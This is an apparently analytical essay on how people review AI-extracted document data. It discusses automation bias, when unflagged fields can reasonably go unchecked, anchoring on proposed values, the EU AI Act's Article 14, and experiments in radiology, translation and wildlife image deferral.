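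Studies of doctors sometimes seem to contradict the claim that people over-trust output that is not flagged. Toda, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software*, had 12 doctors read 200 chest X-rays containing 65 lesions. The software missed 13 lesions, 12 of which were each found by at least one doctor. But the doctors had read every image without the software before they saw its marks, so this shows only that people could find these lesions unaided. A lesion also counted as found even if only one of the 12 doctors found it. Toda and colleagues warn that doctors who see the marks from the start might overlook such lesions.

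*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* is a more serious challenge, because its 19 radiologists read mammograms both with and without software. The study used 31 cancers found between screening rounds, of which the software marked only 16. Even so, the radiologists identified a cancer in 42.1% of their readings with the software and 32.2% without it. Any loss on the 15 unmarked cancers must have been smaller than the gain on the marked ones.

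This does not rule out worse detection of the unmarked cancers, because the total combines them with the marked ones. With the software, the radiologists also became more willing to recall women in general. They recalled 23.9% of the women without cancer, up from 16.9%. This willingness could have helped them catch more of the unmarked cancers too, or made up for a less careful search.

### Highlights in translation

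Professional translators often correct a machine's draft. This is closer to checking extracted data than reading an X-ray is, because translators can compare the output with a source text. In the main part of the *QE4PE* experiment (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 translators corrected Italian or Dutch machine translations of the same English documents. Three translators in each language saw no highlights. The others saw highlights based on an error-detection model, the translation model's own uncertainty, or passages that earlier translators had consistently changed.

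Sarti and colleagues also mapped each set of highlights onto the text edited by translators who had seen no highlights. Their figures make it possible to calculate how much of the unhighlighted text each group changed.

| Share of unhighlighted text changed | Translators without highlights | Translators with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| English to Italian | 3–4% | 8–14% |
| English to Dutch | 11–12% | 6–8% |

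The Dutch results are consistent with over-trust. The Italian results show the opposite pattern, with translators who saw highlights changing more of both the highlighted and the unhighlighted text. With only three people in each condition, differences in personal style could explain much of this. Edits are also a poor measure of corrected errors, since translators often rewrite sentences that are already right.

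The researchers also planted 13 serious errors, such as a missing "no" in a medical finding. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these. But the highlights covered most of the planted errors, and all of them in one condition, so this is mainly evidence that flags help people correct the errors they mark.

Most translators said that the highlights had not influenced their editing. Some said that after seeing the highlights miss errors, they ignored the highlights and checked every sentence. Reviewers who notice missed errors may therefore become more careful. But a clerk who checks only the marked fields won't see the errors the system missed, so the system will look more reliable than it is.

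### Marks on language-model answers

Recent work on language models has mostly tested marks with a different purpose. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) highlighted the facts in a model's answer that came from the user's question. Sixty-three students had up to two minutes to judge whether each answer to an arithmetic or reading question was right. Half the answers in the pool were wrong. Each student saw either only highlighted answers or only plain ones.

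Students with highlights made decisions about a quarter faster and recognised 84% of the correct answers, compared with 79% for students with plain text. But they recognised only 55% of the wrong answers, compared with 72%. Students seem to have taken the highlights as a sign of reliability. The highlights are not flags, so the result is not evidence of how people read unmarked text. But it suggests caution about features meant to help people trace an extracted value to its source, such as a box drawn around the value on the page.

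*Is That Clear?* (2026) tested the effect of including a clarifying question in a language model's response. Participants could ask for changes to responses that contained planted faults. They named the fault in 38% of faulty responses without a clarifying question. When a faulty response included a question, they named the fault 37% of the time if it was away from the question, but only 23% of the time if it was next to the question.

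Readers caught fewer of the faults near the question. If the question had drawn their attention away from the rest of the response, they should have caught fewer of the distant faults instead. A question may suggest to readers that the model has considered that part carefully, whereas a flag marks the part as possibly wrong, so the two could affect readers differently. The experiment is still a reason not to assume that anything that stands out on a screen improves checking nearby and weakens it elsewhere.

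Participants in the same experiment also rarely acted on a vague suspicion. They accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time when they reported noticing the specific fault. When they only suspected that something was wrong, they accepted it 90% of the time, almost as often as when they noticed nothing (92%). Nothing prompts a reviewer to pursue a vague suspicion about an unflagged field, and these figures suggest that few people would do so on their own.

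*Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 63 people after a short trial of an AI tool for literature reviews, and 22 said they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking. That share is worrying for a tool that makes human checks compulsory, but the survey measured what people expect to do and can't settle how they behave. The translators' denial that highlights influenced them is no more reliable, given how differently the two Dutch groups edited.

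### The missing test on extracted data

None of these experiments used fields extracted from documents, and no experiment from 2025 or 2026 is known to make the necessary comparison for extraction. Such a test would give two groups of clerks the same invoices and the same extracted values, including errors the system fails to flag. Only one group would see the flags. The researchers would count how many unflagged errors each group corrected.

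The comparisons with spelling and X-rays make a loss likely, but its size could be quite different for invoices. A radiologist can look straight at a cancer and judge it harmless, but a clerk who compares a wrong date with the invoice will usually recognise the mistake at once. So for simple misreadings, most of the loss would probably come from fields the clerk never checks. Values taken from the wrong column are harder to catch, because the clerk will find the same figure on the page.

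## When leaving unflagged items unchecked is reasonable

The experiments with spelling checkers and X-ray software suggest that people over-trust unmarked output, but that alone does not oblige an organisation to check all of it. The case for exception-only review is economic and runs as follows:

1. Unflagged items are rarely wrong.
2. The organisation knows how often they are wrong.
3. That rate stays stable.
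4. Checking unflagged items costs more than the errors among them.
5. Unflagged items should therefore pass unchecked.

Nobody can compare the two costs without an error rate, so the fourth premise depends on the other three.

### How rare the errors are, and who knows it

In the running example, 4% of all fields are wrong, but the error rate is 1.3% among unflagged fields (1,200 of 92,400) and 37% among flagged ones. Checking a flagged field is therefore about 28 times as likely to find an error, so an organisation that can check only some fields should start with the flagged ones. This argument for leaving unflagged fields unchecked holds even if the model is mediocre, as long as the flags separate wrong fields from correct ones reasonably well.

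Measured error rates are less reassuring. In the test by Sanlier and colleagues, almost 5% of the unanimous answers were wrong, as were 10.5% of the claims that Zhang and colleagues did not set aside as uncertain. A low average can also hide a high error rate in one group. In the version of the example where the model misreads one supplier's invoices, about 19% of that supplier's unflagged fields are wrong, compared with 0.3% of the other suppliers'.

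An organisation can learn the error rate among unflagged fields before launch by having people check every field in a trial batch. Estimating it from confidence scores takes less work. If well-calibrated scores average 0.987 across the unflagged fields, about 1.3% of those fields should be wrong. But the estimate has to be very precise to be useful, and even the well-calibrated add-on that Zhang and colleagues tested was off by an average of 1.3 percentage points, which is as large as the error rate in this example.

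After launch, unflagged errors leave little evidence. RTInsights' *When the Monitoring AI Is Usually Right, Your Team Stops Watching*, a trade-press article, argues that false alarms get noticed and fixed, while a case missed by a trusted system opens no ticket and leaves nothing in the log. The article provides no measurements, but its argument closely fits exception-only review. Complaints are a poor substitute for measurement because a supplier who is paid too little will write in, but one who is paid too much may not.

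If nobody checks unflagged items after launch, the organisation gradually stops knowing the rate that justified leaving them unchecked. The argument therefore supports, at most, letting nearly all unflagged items pass while people check a random audit sample of them.

### Whether the rate lasts

Many organisations receive most of their documents from the same senders on the same forms. If neither the model nor the forms change, they have good reason to expect the same error rate next month. A human checker's accuracy is arguably less stable, because people get tired.

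But suppliers redesign their invoices, providers update their models, and companies start buying from new countries. Confidence scores may not fall when this happens. Suppose one supplier accounts for 2,000 of the unflagged fields. It moves a column on its invoices, and half of those fields are now wrong but still score high. Unflagged errors rise from 1,200 to about 2,200. The review queue stays the same length, so a manager watching it sees nothing unusual.

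RTInsights adds that improving the model can make this worse, because people have more reason to stop verifying after each accurate quarter. If so, an organisation will be slowest to notice a change when the system has worked well for a long time.

### What a check is worth

Even a stable and well-measured error rate doesn't settle whether to check, because some errors matter much more than others. A simple cost rule compares the two sides. Check an item if

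p × q × L > k

where p is the chance that the item is wrong, q is the chance that a check catches the error, L is the cost of the error and k is the cost of the check. The rule includes q because a check that fails to find the error saves nothing.

Checking an unflagged phone number or bank account number might take 30 seconds of a clerk's time at €30 an hour, or €0.25, and catch 90% of errors. A wrong phone number might cost €5 for the ten minutes it takes to find the right one. A wrong account number might cost €400 on average, including the work of recovering the payment, a late fee and a small risk of losing the money. These figures are assumptions, and the error rate is the 1.3% from the example.

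| | Phone number | Bank account number |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | €5 | €400 |
| Expected saving from a check | €0.06 | €4.68 |
| Cost of a check | €0.25 | €0.25 |
| Error rate at which a check pays for itself | 5.6% | 0.07% |

The clerk should check the account number but not the phone number. Leaving account numbers unchecked would be reasonable only if fewer than about one in 1,400 were wrong, and few organisations could show that their error rate is that low.

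Automatic checks can change whether a human check is worthwhile. An IBAN, the standard European account number, contains two check digits calculated from the rest, so software can detect about 99% of misreadings at almost no cost. If every error were a misreading, the expected saving from a human check would fall to about €0.05, and the clerk should skip it. But check digits can't detect a valid account number copied from the wrong place, such as the customer's own account. If one error in ten is of this kind, the expected saving is about €0.51 and the human check is worthwhile again. The margin is thin, because a clerk who finds the same number on the page may well approve it. With a catch rate of 50%, the saving is only €0.28.

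Whether a field is worth checking also depends on the screen. On a highlight screen, a clerk who already has the invoice open to correct another field might need only five seconds to compare the phone number. That costs about €0.04, so even the phone number is worth checking. It may not be if someone has to fetch the document first.

But reviewers sometimes spoil correct values when they check them. In the running example, reviewers are assumed to wrongly change 1% of the correct fields they see. If they did the same with unflagged fields, then out of every 10,000 they would correct 117 errors and introduce 99. The expected saving on the account number would drop from €4.68 to about €0.73. If fewer than about 1.1% of the unflagged fields were wrong, checking them would make the data worse. This is probably the best argument for leaving low-risk fields unchecked, and it holds even when labour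 is free. An organisation needs to know how often its reviewers spoil correct values before it orders more checking.

The rule also gives too low a value for some checks because it treats each item separately. A clerk who finds that the model took one supplier's amount from the wrong column corrects one field and also learns why hundreds of others are wrong. The first few checks on a new supplier or layout can therefore be worth far more than p × q × L, while the thousandth check on a familiar one may be worth less.

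### When too little checking is complacency

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a missed error proves complacency only if the person checked less than an optimal observer would have. Even an optimal observer misses errors, because checking takes time and effort. If checking phone numbers is not worth it, a clerk who never opens an invoice to check one will let every wrong number through without being complacent.

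Moray and Inagaki also thought the label unfair to operators, for the same reason as Alberdi and colleagues after them. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their objection. Investigators still use the label often. According to the article, Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed cases involving track workers since 2005 and named complacency and over-familiarity as a factor in 75% of them, more often than any other factor. Those workers were not monitoring automation, but here too, without an estimate of how much caution was optimal, we can't tell from the figure who was careless and who was sensible but unlucky.

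Calculating the best way to monitor automation can show that apparent complacency is something else. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* measured how efficiently people divided their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, using data from earlier experiments. People using automation with constant, high reliability monitored it inefficiently, which looked like complacency. But they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them less efficient. In this model, the best pattern of monitoring was the same however reliable the automation was. Under the cost rule for documents, a lower error rate weakens the case for checking, so the simulation's optimum should not be applied to invoices.

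In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained complacency as a shift of attention from an automated task to the manual tasks people have to do at the same time. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had found in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993) that people with several tasks were most complacent about automation whose reliability was high and constant. When monitoring was their only task, its reliability made no difference. Parasuraman and Manzey accepted that the shift of attention may be rational, even though it can delay or prevent the discovery of an error.

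The two accounts are compatible, but a manager applying them would ask different questions after a clerk using a highlight screen approved a wrong account number. On Moray and Inagaki's view, the manager should ask whether the check was worth making. At the costs assumed above it was, so the clerk checked too little. But a clerk can't work out how much checking is optimal without knowing the error rate and the cost of an error, so an employer who never measured them has a weak complaint against the clerk.

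If clerks miss errors in unflagged fields because other work takes their attention, a manager would do more by shortening the queue of flagged fields than by reminding clerks to be careful. Flagged fields compete for attention as the manual tasks did in the experiments, so a clerk with 300 of them to clear by noon will tend to neglect the rest. This fits the evidence that flags can reduce checking elsewhere. Rearranging the screen might not help at all. In *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency* (1997), Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the automated task to the centre of the display, and people still monitored it poorly. The effect could be weaker in document review, because these experiments used simulated flight, where the displays keep changing, and a clerk can return to an invoice at any time.

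A third proposal is to drop the word. According to Aerossurance, safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones recommended in 2012 that investigators ask whether people perceived the risk and, if so, how much of it they were willing to tolerate. This distinction is useful for document review because the two cases need different responses. A clerk who believes the system has verified every unflagged field has not perceived the risk, and telling them the error rate could change what they do. If a clerk knows the rate and still skips the phone numbers, they have accepted the risk and are probably right to do so.

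### Two reviewers and one wrong field

Suppose two companies use the same extraction system and receive the same invoice. The system extracts the wrong total and the wrong bank account number, but flags only the total. At the first company, Anna sees the whole invoice beside all the extracted fields. At the second, Bruno sees only the total and a small image of the part of the invoice it came from. Both correct the total and approve the invoice, so the same wrong account number remains in both databases. An auditor who looked only at the databases would record the same failure at both companies.

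By the standard of Jovchevski and colleagues, only Anna can have over-trusted the account number, because only she could have compared it with the invoice. The stored error doesn't prove that she did, since she may have compared the two numbers and overlooked a digit, or her employer may have told her to look only at the flags. Bruno may also believe that unflagged fields are reliable, but a sceptic in his position would have approved the same invoice. Training might lead Anna to catch the next wrong account number, but it can't help Bruno catch it because he can't compare the number with the invoice.

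The manager who set the threshold at Bruno's company had time to think, and could have had a sample of unflagged fields checked and asked what a wrong account number would cost. Skipping all this and keeping a default threshold would come close to automation bias in the standard sense. But if the manager measured the error rate, applied the cost rule and accepted the remaining risk, they did not over-trust the system, even though this payment went to the wrong account.

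If the accounting software lists an invoice as "verified", the person who sends the payment may reasonably assume that somebody checked the account number. If nobody did, the mistake comes from the misleading label rather than from any particular faith in AI.

Bruno's case would fall somewhere in between if the software let him open the full invoice with one click. He could then get to the contrary evidence, and whether he should have looked would depend on how the extra seconds compared with the loss they could prevent.

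### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law deals mainly with people in Anna's position. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable overseers "to remain aware" that they may tend to rely too much on the system's output, which the Act calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that this is the only psychological bias the Act names and, to their knowledge, the first any EU law has explicitly mentioned.

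The duty does not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as education and asylum decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

Most invoice processing will probably never come under Article 14. The European Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk. Even in the listed fields, the Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, provided they don't profile people. Recital 53 gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data, which describes much document extraction.

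Where the article does apply, an awareness duty could help someone like Anna. Suppose a high-risk system extracts dates of birth from asylum applications, and a caseworker sees only the flagged ones. The caseworker can understand automation bias and still miss every unflagged error. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will treat the duty as merely giving notice. They argue that, because the article requires effective oversight, it should demand measures that make over-reliance less likely. On that reading, a provider whose screen hides the unflagged fields might have to explain how anyone could oversee them.

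Article 14 binds the provider, but over-reliance happens at the deployer, the Act's term for the organisation that uses the system. The deployer controls the clerks' workload and training and, in products like Microsoft's, the threshold. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that deployers must also enable awareness of the bias as far as they control its causes. But making the people assigned to oversight aware of the bias would not inform a manager who only sets the threshold or a colleague who later relies on the data.

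They also warn that the duty could encourage providers to push people into overcorrecting, for example by notifying them of doubts about an output. In extraction, a provider could do this by flagging more fields. The deployer would then have a longer queue to review, and an applicant might suffer if a caseworker changed a correct date of birth.

A breach would be difficult to prove because a single decision rarely shows that someone was biased. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to depend on experts who review the conditions of oversight, including the time stamps on decisions. They also point out that for many oversight decisions, nobody knows the unbiased answer. Extraction is easier in this respect because the document usually shows the correct value. Time stamps could show that Anna approved an invoice in two seconds, but they provide no evidence about a field that Bruno never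 saw. A record of who set the threshold and what they knew about the errors below it would be better evidence in that case.

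## How a proposed value affects the reviewer

Anna and Bruno both corrected the wrong total. Other reviewers might have approved it, because the screen shows the AI's proposed value before they look for the right one. The running example assumes that reviewers correct 90% of the wrong fields that reach them. Whether that is realistic depends partly on how the proposed value affects their judgement.

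### Finding a value and confirming one

Suppose the sample invoice prints a subtotal of €1,020 just above the tax and the total of €1,224. A clerk with an empty field to fill looks for the word "total" and copies the number beside it. If the model has already entered €1,020, the sum check fails by €204, the system flags the total, and the clerk has to decide whether €1,020 is right. The quickest way is to look for 1,020 on the page. The number is clearly printed in the correct column, so the clerk may approve it without reading its label.

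Searching for the number in this way exposes most misread digits, but not a real number copied from the wrong place.

The proposed value can also sway a clerk who does read the labels. Anchoring, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, is the tendency to rely too heavily on an initial value or suggestion. If an invoice lists both an "invoice amount" and an "amount payable", the clerk may favour whichever the AI proposed. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, cite evidence that anchoring on AI output increases when people have little time to decide.

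Accepting a value may take one click, while rejecting it also means finding the right value and typing it in. Anchoring and effort can lead to the same wrong approval, but they call for different remedies. Making values easier to reject would reduce the effort, but the reviewer would still see the proposed value. Hiding the value, or having someone extract it again, would remove the anchor but lose much of the labour saving.

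### Dependent verification

Survey researchers knew about this problem long before language models. In a typical survey, one coder reads a person's description of their job and assigns it an occupation code, and a second coder checks the result. This check is called dependent verification if the second coder can see the first one's code. *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) reported that coders checking this way missed at least half of the errors. In a second task, checkers received a list of the homes in an area and had to add any that were missing, but they added only 81% of the missing homes.

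A reviewer who sees a proposed value is doing dependent verification too. If clerks in the running example caught only half of the 2,800 flagged errors instead of 90%, 1,400 would remain instead of 280, and the total after review would rise from 1,528 to 2,648. More than half of the remaining errors would be in fields the system had flagged. At the 90% catch rate, 1,200 of the 1,528 remaining errors are in fields the system never flagged. An organisation therefore needs to know its catch rate before it decides whether to improve its flagging or its reviewing.

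The alternative is independent verification, in which the second person works without seeing the first answer. Lyberg and colleagues say it finds more errors but costs more, is harder to run and produces errors of its own. Its advantage may be modest in data extraction. Gartlehner (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, summarised earlier studies of people extracting data for medical reviews. Error rates were 34% to 36% when one person worked alone, 16% to 24% when a second person verified the first one's work, and 14% to 16% when two people extracted independently. These ranges come from different studies, but taken at face value, having a second person verify the first one's work removed about 30% to 55% of the errors.

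In Beck and colleagues' summary, Lyberg and colleagues' explanation is that people try to save mental effort, rely on shortcuts, are less critical of sources they like or trust, and expect a suggestion to follow some logic. The last could matter a good deal with AI, because a clerk who sees €1,020 from the model may assume that some logic produced it.

### An experiment with emissions data

Beck and colleagues ran an experiment on the first three of these ideas. It is the closest test so far of how people check extracted data. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, such as a company's Scope 3 emissions in 2020, and the participant had to say whether it was correct. Scope 1 covers a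 company's direct emissions, Scope 2 covers the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions along its value chain. A short set of rules on every screen explained which figures counted.

The values came from people, not an AI. Experts supplied the right answers, and the researchers wrote the wrong values themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made in earlier work.

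The researchers varied three things at random, producing eight groups (a 2×2×2 design). Half the participants had to type the correct value whenever they rejected a proposed value, while the other half only had to mark it as wrong. The first three proposed values were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, where four of the values were wrong for everyone.

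In *Bias in the Loop* (2026), participants who had to type a correction let more errors through, as the researchers had predicted, but they also rejected fewer correct values. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and a regression that adjusted for differences between participants showed no effect on accuracy. The abstract mentions only the errors that got through, which makes the requirement sound more harmful than it was.

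Whether such a requirement helps depends on how many of the values are wrong. Four in seven were wrong in the experiment, but little more than one in three are wrong in the running example's queue. Needless rejections matter more when most values are correct, so the same two changes in behaviour would reduce wrong decisions in that queue. A plausible mechanism is that someone who has to find a replacement may discover that the proposed value was right.

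One unusual table weakens this argument. The value for BlackBerry was technically correct, but participants could see that only if they knew the difference between two ways of measuring Scope 2 emissions, and few invoice fields require such specialized knowledge. Just 21% judged the value correctly. It was probably one of only three correct values among the seven tables, so it may account for much of the needless rejection in the experiment.

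The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. Beck and colleagues suggest that organisations worried about missed errors could have one group judge the values and another correct the rejected ones. A needless rejection would then take some of the second group's time without necessarily harming the data, whereas a missed error would go straight into the database.

Early experience of the AI made no meaningful difference. Participants who had seen three wrong values judged the next seven about as well as those who had seen three correct ones. This is some evidence against the idea that early errors make people more careful, but three tables are a very short history compared with months of accurate output. The bonus had no meaningful effect either, but it averaged only £0.075 per person, so this is weak evidence about larger incentives. Beck and colleagues also think participants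 may already have been doing their best on a difficult task.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with a more favourable view caught fewer errors and were less accurate overall, even after the researchers adjusted for demographics and time spent. The sceptics rejected more values of every kind, including correct ones. Rejecting values readily improves accuracy when four in seven are wrong, but the sceptics' advantage could shrink or reverse in a queue of mostly correct items. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so the result does not show that making clerks more sceptical would make them more accurate.

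How often participants caught an error depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of errors that altered the digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong cell, such as the right scope in the wrong year. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to apply the definitions.

The first two rates differ in the direction the €1,020 example suggests, but the gap is small. Most participants evidently did compare the value with its row and column. The question may have helped them by telling them which year and scope labels to look for. A review screen that shows only a number and a box on the page gives less help. The percentages also rest on very few tables, because no participant saw more than seven wrong values. Anchoring may not be the cause of the 31%, since people who don't understand the definitions would probably struggle without a proposed value too.

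The detection rate averages about 67% across the four types of error, counting wrong years and wrong scopes separately. At that rate, clerks in the running example would leave about 930 flagged errors uncorrected instead of 280. The number may be higher still, because Beck and colleagues counted an error as caught once the participant rejected the value, whether or not the participant could supply the right one.

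Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a screen whether or not they judged correctly. An auditor relying on time stamps would therefore have missed most of the mistakes in this experiment.

Everyone in the experiment saw a proposed value, so the experiment can't show how many errors they would have made extracting the figures themselves. Beck and colleagues regret the missing comparison. Participants also saw every item, and nothing on the screen marked any as doubtful. Like a flagged queue, the task had a high share of wrong values, but a clerk who knows that the system deferred to a human may judge a value differently.

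### Trials in systematic reviews

Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared AI-assisted and human-only extraction side by side in six ongoing systematic reviews, covering 9,341 data items from 63 studies. In the AI-assisted process, Claude extracted the data and a person verified them. Adjudicators who did not know which process had produced which data then judged the results.

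The AI-assisted data were 91.0% accurate and the human-only data 89.0%. Major errors, which could lead to a wrong conclusion, affected 2.5% of the AI-assisted items and 2.7% of the human-only items. Gartlehner's slides break the errors down by type.

| Share of all items | AI-assisted | Human-only |
|---|---|---|
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% |
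| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The AI-assisted process did at least as well on everything except fabricated data, and it missed fewer items, perhaps because the model found information that a person reading alone would have overlooked. This is good evidence that starting from an AI's answers does not necessarily lead to worse data.

Final accuracy is weak evidence that the reviewers resisted the proposed values, because it depends on both the model and the person checking it. A model that gets 10% of items wrong, with a reviewer who catches 10% of the errors, leaves 9% of items wrong, and so does a model that gets 30% wrong with a reviewer who catches 70%. About 75 fabricated items got past a human check, which is a warning sign because a reviewer who looked for a made-up number in the paper should usually have failed to find it.

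The human-only process may also have involved proposed values, because the slides describe the AI as replacing one of the people who would normally do the work. If the second person in that process was checking a colleague's entries, the trial compared an AI's first draft with a human's rather than with fresh extraction. The adjudicators also went back to the published paper only where extractions differed, so a mistake made in both processes would have counted as correct.

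Verifying the AI's work was faster overall, with a median of 84 minutes per study compared with 125. It was slower in one of the six reviews, on nerve blocks for pain after heart and chest surgery, where the median rose from 60 minutes to 85. Showing a proposed value is meant to save time, but a shorter time could reflect either efficient checking or hasty acceptance.

*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) compared data extraction with and without proposed values, which helps isolate their effect. Thirteen clinical research coordinators each extracted data from two trial protocols. For one protocol they corrected a spreadsheet that an AI had filled in, and for the other they started with an empty one. They completed the AI-assisted tasks faster, but that doesn't show whether the proposed values misled them. Finding out would require counting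 the AI errors they left uncorrected and comparing them with the errors they made on the same fields when they started with an empty spreadsheet.

Gartlehner and colleagues used Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced all three. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is a protocol for a similar comparison with a more recent version of Claude.

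### Wrong suggestions and experience

Wrong suggestions can mislead even trained reviewers, though an experienced clerk might be harder to mislead than a new one. The best evidence comes from radiology, where researchers can show people the same image with and without a wrong suggestion. Dratsch and colleagues found that radiologists reading mammograms tended to favour an AI's classification even when it was incorrect. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) likewise concludes that readers' accuracy fell sharply when AI suggestions were wrong. He rates the evidence as limited because it comes from single studies or from designs such as simulated reading.

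People don't follow AI output in every setting. In the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. The doctors with access had to consult the chatbot, unlike a clerk who finds the answer already filled in, and the trial suggests that merely making a good answer available may have little influence.

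*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment closer to the clerk's situation. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans. Each read every scan twice, once with an AI's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. In ten scans, the AI had marked at least one healthy vessel as an aneurysm. The radiologists rated each vessel from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm).

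The table shows how often they gave a rating of 1 to the healthy vessels that the AI had wrongly marked.

| Readers (three in each group) | Without the AI's marks | With the AI's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Qualified radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Qualified neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Only the trainees' ratings changed significantly. The trainees also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for these healthy vessels 21 times with the AI's marks and 9 times without them. The marks seem not to have affected the neuroradiologists, but each group had only three people, so one cautious or confident reader could have changed the pattern. A rating of 2 still meant that an aneurysm was unlikely, so part of the trainees' shift was a loss of confidence rather than acceptance of the AI's answer.

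The study's set-up probably strengthened the effect. Before the first session, Kim and colleagues showed the readers five cases in which the AI was right, to build trust, and told them to look at the AI's marks before the original images. Reviewers follow much the same order when a review screen opens with the proposed value already in the field.

The AI also helped the trainees, who found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, though this drop was not statistically significant. New staff may gain the most from AI in detection and still need supervision when using it, because its wrong suggestions can mislead them.

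Experience did not protect people in the same way in the spelling-checker experiment, where the stronger writers lost the most when the software failed to mark an error. The two results are compatible because a skilled person can recognise a wrong suggestion on sight but has to search for an unmarked error. In document review, experienced clerks would therefore be most valuable on the flagged fields, provided that their skill is knowledge of the documents. Years of general office work may not help a clerk who has never seen a particular supplier's invoices.

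Some of the radiologists' deference was unrelated to whether they believed the AI. Two of the nine said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up a marked vessel even if they doubted that it contained an aneurysm, and one noted that radiologists have to justify a contrary opinion to the referring doctor. A clerk who must give a written reason for overruling the system, but not for accepting its value, has a similar incentive to approve a total they suspect is wrong.

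## How being told an item was flagged changes judgement

In exception-only review, reviewers know before reading an item that the system flagged it as possibly wrong. The running example does not account for this knowledge, and assumes that reviewers perform equally well regardless of how many flagged fields are wrong.

Simulations of people and AI working together usually assume that people judge a case the AI defers to them exactly as they would judge it on their own. Researchers have a person and a model answer the same cases separately, so the person answers with no AI present. They then work out which cases the model would have deferred, use the person's answers for those and the model's answers for the rest, and count how many are right.

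A flag could break this assumption by signalling that the case is difficult, which might make the reviewer read more carefully or doubt a value they would otherwise have accepted. It can also change how common the reviewer expects errors to be. A clerk who sees only flagged fields gets a long run of smudged or ambiguous ones, which may be more tiring than a mix of easy and hard fields.

A catch rate estimated from ordinary documents may also overstate how many errors reviewers catch in hard cases. In the wildlife study described next, earlier volunteers had matched the agreed answer on about 96% of a broad set of images. Other people, shown no message from the AI, got only 58% right on images that the model had deferred. The two groups may have differed in skill, and the researchers chose images that the model often got wrong, but the gap is still a reason not to use a clerk's average accuracy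 to predict performance on flagged fields.

### Deferred wildlife images

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested the assumption in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Most of these photographs show no animal, because heat or wind can set off the camera. An AI sorted them into "animal" and "no animal" and deferred to a human when its score fell within an uncertain middle range.

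The researchers recruited 198 people online and showed each person 80 images. The AI had deferred on all 80, and its prediction was wrong for half. Each person saw 20 images with no message, 20 with a message that the AI had deferred, 20 with only the AI's prediction, and 20 with both. The researchers did not tell participants that the AI had deferred on every image.

| Message shown with the image | Correct answers |
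|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| Deferral only | 61.9% |
| Prediction only | about 56.5% |
| Deferral and prediction | about 59% |

The last two figures follow from the published averages. Telling people about the deferral without showing the prediction improved accuracy by a statistically significant 3.5 percentage points over no message. Showing the prediction reduced accuracy by about 2.4 points on average. An extraction screen that flags a field and shows the proposed value corresponds to the last row, where the two effects nearly cancelled out.

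The prediction did harm because people followed it more when it was wrong. Compared with seeing no message, seeing only the AI's prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points on images the AI had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on images it had misclassified. People already tended to agree with the AI's correct answers, so those predictions could help less. People were also more easily swayed when they were unsure of their own answer.

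These two figures give a break-even point. If a share *s* of the predictions are right, showing them helps when

5.1 × s > 8.7 × (1 − s)

which means that more than 63% must be right. In the running example, 37% of the flagged fields are wrong, so 63% of the proposed values are right and the gains and losses would almost exactly cancel out. Extracted text will have different effects from wildlife photographs, but the same reasoning applies. The better the flags are at selecting wrong values, the weaker the case for showing those values to the reviewer.

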